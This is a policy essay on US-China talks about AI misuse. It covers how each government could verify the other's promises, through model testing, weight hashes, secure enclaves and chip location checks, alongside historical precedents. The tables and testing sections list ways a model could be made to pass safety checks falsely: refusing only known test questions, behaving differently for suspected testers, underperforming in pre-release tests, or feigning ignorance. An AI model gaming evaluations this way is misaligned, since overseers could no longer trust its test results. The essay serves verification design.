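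Talks can also make a government reluctant to protect itself. In December 2025 the Trump administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon because officials feared that sanctions would endanger the wider trade deal, according to CSIS. Trump gave a similar explanation for the delay over Megaspeed. A sceptic could reasonably expect officials to hold back to protect the AI dialogue too.

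Talks could also leak information, which matters more when the lead is small. If American companies were two years ahead, a hint that saved a Chinese rival one month would shrink their lead by about 4%. If they are four months ahead, the same hint would shrink it by 25%. Finally, a rival can use talks to buy time, by attending meetings and promising answers while its companies catch up. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so much for competition that it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

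These are good arguments against ambitious talks but weaker ones against narrow talks about misuse, which need not involve unreleased models or any slowdown in development. A government can't gain much time by discussing DNA orders, because its rival's companies keep building models during the talks.

The record since September also counts against the fear that the dialogue would make Washington timid. In the two months after agreeing to it, the United States sanctioned the five companies, banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies (Chen, 2026, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*) and tightened the chip rules just before a summit. When it held back, it did so to protect trade, and the trade talks would continue without the AI dialogue.

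Narrow talks don't need a high chance of success to be worth holding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a round takes 1 unit of officials' time and a useful agreement would be worth 50 units. The round is worthwhile if the chance of agreement is above 2%. If the talks also leaked secrets worth 20 units, the chance would have to be above 42%. The former American officials whom Kimmel surveyed were pessimistic about most topics, but their doubts are a better reason to choose topics that take little time and risk few secrets than to avoid talks altogether.

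### Which obstacles would stop a narrow agreement?

In the table, a narrow agreement means DNA screening, a common testing method and parallel limits on biological and chemical help from AI models. A wider one would include joint tests of unreleased models, limits on development, or promises about state hacking.

| Obstacle | Narrow agreement | Wider agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Not a barrier unless Beijing suspends all talks | Blocks limits on development |
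| Accusations of copying | Little effect | Blocks joint tests and makes it hard to share information about users |
| State hacking | Little effect | Blocks promises about infrastructure |
| Trump's opposition to regulation | Keeps it voluntary on the American side | Blocks binding rules |
| China's push for fast adoption | Little effect | Makes limits on releasing models harder |
| No visible technical experts | Blocks a common test until they join | Blocks it too |
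| Different meanings of "safety" | Negotiators can avoid it by naming specific harms | Serious |

A dispute over another issue could end both kinds of talks. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and AI talks that share its negotiators could lapse with it. Beijing could also walk out over Taiwan, as it did from nuclear talks in 2024. The two governments can't remove that risk, but they could reduce the damage by having testers agree early on a written method, which each country could keep using after the talks ended.

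The lack of visible experts is the easiest obstacle to remove. Each president could name a technical lead at the Miami summit in December without giving up any chips, secrets or positions on regulation.

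## Could either side tell whether the other was keeping its word?

Each side could check most promises about how public models behave, because anyone who can use a model can test whether it refuses dangerous requests. Promises about what happens inside a company are harder to check, and promises about unreleased models are the hardest. The September agreement raises none of these problems, because each country will know whether the other attends the dialogue and responds to messages on the incident channel.

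### What outsiders can test

American officials already test Chinese models without Beijing's help. They examined Kimi K3 with British testers, and NIST reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. NIST found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. If Chinese developers promised stronger safeguards, American officials could probably tell whether the safeguards had changed.

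A safety test's result can depend on how the tester runs the model. The American tests that found DeepSeek's models easy to jailbreak used downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Such a test leaves out any filters on the company's own service. Testing through the service includes those filters but shows the company the questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could then train its model to behave safely only on those questions.

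Testers can write new dangerous requests to check whether a model was trained to refuse only the ones they have used before. Suppose it refuses 196 of 200 old requests but only 120 of 200 new ones of the same kind. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

A company could also recognise the testers and give them a stricter model. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions when they detected a laboratory test. Testers can reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts, or by downloading the model's weights if the developer has published them.

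China would have more trouble checking American compliance than the United States would have checking China's. Americans can download the best Chinese models, but the best American models are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. A Chinese tester who got an account and sent thousands of dangerous requests would look like a criminal or someone copying the model. The two governments could solve this by giving each other's testers a fixed number of approved accounts, though a dishonest company could then treat those accounts differently.

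### Promises about what happens inside a company

| Commitment | What an outsider could see | How a developer could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by public models | Answers to new test questions | Refuse only known questions, or only suspected testers |
| Testing before release | A report of the results | Test a different version, or make the model underperform |
| Monitoring users | Whether the company bans decoy accounts | Invent bans, or ignore favoured customers |
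| Removing dangerous data | What the model knows and how quickly it relearns the rest | Train the model to feign ignorance |
| Limits on unreleased models | Leaks, company disclosures and large computing sites | Hide the model |

A test report is useful only if it describes the model that customers get. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers often change a model between outside testing and release. Such changes are easy to detect in an open-weight model. The testers can record a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights, which changes if anyone alters them. Once the weights are published, anyone can compute their hash and compare it with the testers' record. Other laboratories can also repeat the tests, so a developer that lied about the results would risk exposure within days.

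With a closed model, outsiders cannot compute the hash and can test only the public service, filters included.

Governments could use decoys to check how well AI companies monitor their users. An approved tester would open an account, behave like a ransomware gang and see how long the company took to notice. The result would be better evidence than a count of banned accounts, which a company could inflate. The test would not reveal whether the company ignored hackers working for its own government. An auditor would need to see the company's records to find that out.

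Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a developer removed material from a model's training data, since a model that seems ignorant may only be refusing to answer. If the model is open-weight, testers could train it on a little of that material. If it then quickly recovered a whole subject, the developer had probably hidden the knowledge without removing it. Nobody outside Moonshot can fully check its figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because they depend on a comparison with an unfiltered version that Moonshot did not release.

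Evidence of this kind is scarce even without a rival government involved. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no company had proved that its misuse safeguards met its own thresholds. Many failures to meet a shared standard would therefore probably be unintentional, and a government might learn from its rival's tests that its own companies' safeguards did not work.

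Outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists. But a terrorist cannot use such a model unless someone steals it, leaks it or gives them access. For most unreleased models, a standard on misuse can therefore require only that companies protect the weights and test the model before release.

### The 2015 promise on commercial spying

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. They did not ban spying for national security. They set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime, but no inspections.

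The best public evidence of compliance came from FireEye, a private American security firm that had investigated break-ins at its customers and watched 72 groups it suspected of operating from China. In June 2016 it reported that the groups' successful intrusions had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10. This suggested restraint, but much of the fall came before the agreement. Xi was reorganising the armed forces at the time, and in 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking. FireEye also could not count intrusions it failed to detect, so the count would also have fallen if attackers had become better at hiding.

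According to American officials, the improvement did not last. In November 2018 a senior NSA official said China was violating the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with stealing business secrets from dozens of companies while working with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusation.

These disputes were hard to settle because the promise was worded in terms of the hacker's motive. Investigators can show that a hacker took the design of a jet engine, but they have more trouble showing why. A standard for AI should therefore avoid depending on intent. For example, "the model refuses to write ransomware" is much easier to check than "the developer does not knowingly help criminals."

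### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The ban depends partly on purpose, because countries may keep dangerous organisms for peaceful uses such as making vaccines. Members exchange information about their laboratories, and any of them can complain to the UN Security Council, but no inspectorate checks what they report.

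The Soviet Union helped create the convention and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when scientists defected, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

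Soviet cheating, which lasted nearly two decades, is the strongest precedent for a sceptic. But Soviet leaders cheated because they wanted the weapons, and neither Washington nor Beijing has a comparable reason to want its public chatbots to help terrorists. The precedent is more worrying for promises that would limit the governments themselves, such as a ban on using AI in their own weapons research.

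### Resolution 1540

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to get weapons of mass destruction. States must also secure related materials and control their export.

A Security Council committee asks governments to report on their laws and records what each has done. More than 180 have reported at least once. Outsiders can confirm that a country has adopted a law, but the committee has no inspectors to check whether customs officers enforce it. Many countries have passed new laws since 2004, though nobody can say how many attacks the resolution has prevented.

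A shared AI standard that relied on such reports would have the same gap. Either government could show the other a law or regulation requiring biological testing without proving that any company had done the tests. With AI, outsiders can at least test a model themselves once it is public.

### Fentanyl

In the Brookings essays, Kyle Chan writes that the two countries have cooperated on counternarcotics, "albeit to a limited degree". The case of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, shows what each side could observe about the other.

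Xi promised in 2018 to control all fentanyl-type drugs, and China did so in May 2019. Americans could read the new rule and see its results in the mail, as direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China fell sharply. Traffickers adapted by buying the ingredients, called precursors, from Chinese suppliers and making the drug in Mexico. China suspended cooperation in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, resumed it after a summit in 2023 and controlled three more precursors in 2024. After the Busan meeting in 2025, Washington halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and Beijing restricted exports of 13 chemicals to North America.

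American deaths from synthetic opioids fell from about 76,000 in 2023 to about 48,000 in 2024. Researchers disagree about how much Chinese controls contributed, since treatment and changes in drug use may also have helped.

The United States could see without inspectors in Chinese factories that China had kept one promise and that criminals had found a way around it. Similarly, victims and security companies see attacks that misuse AI. But tracing an attack to a model is harder than tracing a chemical to a supplier, so a fall in attacks would be weak evidence that either country's developers were complying.

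### Is AI too easy to hide?

Michael O'Hanlon argues in the Brookings essays that AI and biology will be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because laboratories and computers lack "large, distinctive physical footprints". Inspectors can look for an enrichment plant, but a biological laboratory may look like any other, and a computer running a dangerous model looks the same as one running a harmless model.

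Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, takes nearly the opposite view. Training a frontier model needs huge, expensive sites and chips that few companies can make. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each sensitive nuclear good under export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Whether either side could detect a violation depends partly on how much computing power the violation requires. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The model Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit in the memory of about 20 H100s, so a data centre just large enough to hold the model would be about 500 times too small for satellites to find reliably.

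Important research can also be done with little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the techniques behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that researchers developed about half of those techniques with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

O'Hanlon's argument is therefore a good one against trying to find every criminal who runs a model. It matters less for a standard for developers, because the companies that train frontier models are few and well known. O'Hanlon also thinks some control is possible, and suggests "societal verification" of leading scientists. Scher proposes similar measures for secret AI projects, such as interviews with researchers and rewards for whistleblowers. Scher's template is an American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays whistleblowers 10 to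 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A Chinese engineer who reported a Chinese company to Americans would need much more than money, and Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

### How ready are the tools?

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. The table combines some of those ratings with newer work.

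| Tool | What it could show | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | What equipment is there and what staff say about it | Usable now, if the host agrees |
| Power monitoring | That a large computing site is running | Usable now for rough detection |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term, using software |
| Secure testing | How a secret model does on secret questions | Pilot with one small model |
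| Recording data-centre traffic | Whether declared work matches the traffic | Design only |
| Meters on chips | How much computing a developer used | Needs research and new hardware |
| Proof of training | How a developer trained a model | Needs research |

Inspections require the inspected country's consent but no new technology. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. Governments might accept resident auditors more easily. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, though they work for their own government, not a rival's.

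A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a coded message from a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip must be close. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates the method as highly effective and not invasive. Beijing may consider it invasive, because Washington would mainly use it to catch smuggled chips. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" and mentioned American calls to track chips.

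Most hardware tools also measure the wrong thing for a standard on misuse. A meter could show that a company had trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, but not whether the model would help someone make a virus.

Secure testing is more relevant. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) described a trial in which Google kept its model secret from the testers and the testers kept their questions secret from Google. The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. The enclave produced a signed hash of its software, which both sides could check before sending anything in. It then ran the model on the questions, which covered weapons, cyberattacks and other subjects, and released the results.

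This could in principle let American officials test an unreleased Chinese model without either side revealing its secrets. The trial fell far short of that, using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, on a single H100. The testers could not inspect all of Google's code and relied on Google's own services to verify the enclave. The protection also fails if the chip maker and the cloud company work together to break it. Chinese officials would be unlikely to trust an American chip in an American company's data centre, and Americans would be just as suspicious of Huawei equipment.

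NIST reports that the American testing centre has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, the non-profit whose software ran the trial. More trials could fix some of the technical faults, but Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were already a bigger obstacle than computing cost.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design meant to avoid the problem of whose chip to trust. Devices on a data centre's cables would hash all traffic. Each side could watch the hashes through a passive splitter, which copies the light in a cable and has no processor to tamper with. An auditor could later pick hashes at random and have the original data checked in a secure facility. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Nobody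 has built the device yet, and it would not detect a hidden second data centre.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. An agreement in 2027 could not rely on them.

### How much checking does a misuse standard need?

It needs much less than a pause in AI development, because a country that breaks a misuse standard also exposes itself.

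*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause and finds that cooperation can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. For misuse, a little monitoring is enough. In the safeguards game described earlier, a country that was lax alone would gain 6, but the extra harm to itself would reduce that to 1. If its rival noticed and dropped its own safeguards for one round, the cheating country would lose 5, so a 20% chance of discovery would be enough to cancel the gain. During a pause, a secret advance might be worth 50, and losing 5 afterwards would not deter a country from cheating.

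That is why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes such extensive checks. It would track chips, put inspectors in data centres and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power outside a monitored site. These checks suit its aim of stopping further AI development, but a standard on misuse could not justify them.

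For closed models, the two governments could start by testing each other's public services with new questions several times a year. If a model failed, the testing government would privately tell the developer's government and test again after a month. Domestic auditors could check company records and give the other government a short summary without customers' names. They might lie to protect a national champion, but the lie would be hard to sustain if the model kept failing the other side's tests. Chinese state media have asked for outside audits of American companies, and the Center for American Progress mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Beijing may therefore accept some checking if it applies equally to both countries.

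Open-weight models need more evidence before release, because the copies cannot be recalled if a model fails a test afterwards. The developer should have a domestic laboratory test the model by a method both governments have agreed on, and send the other government the results and a hash of the weights before releasing the model. A developer could still cheat once, but its rivals would find out when they downloaded the model, and both governments would have good reason to demand stricter tests of its next one.
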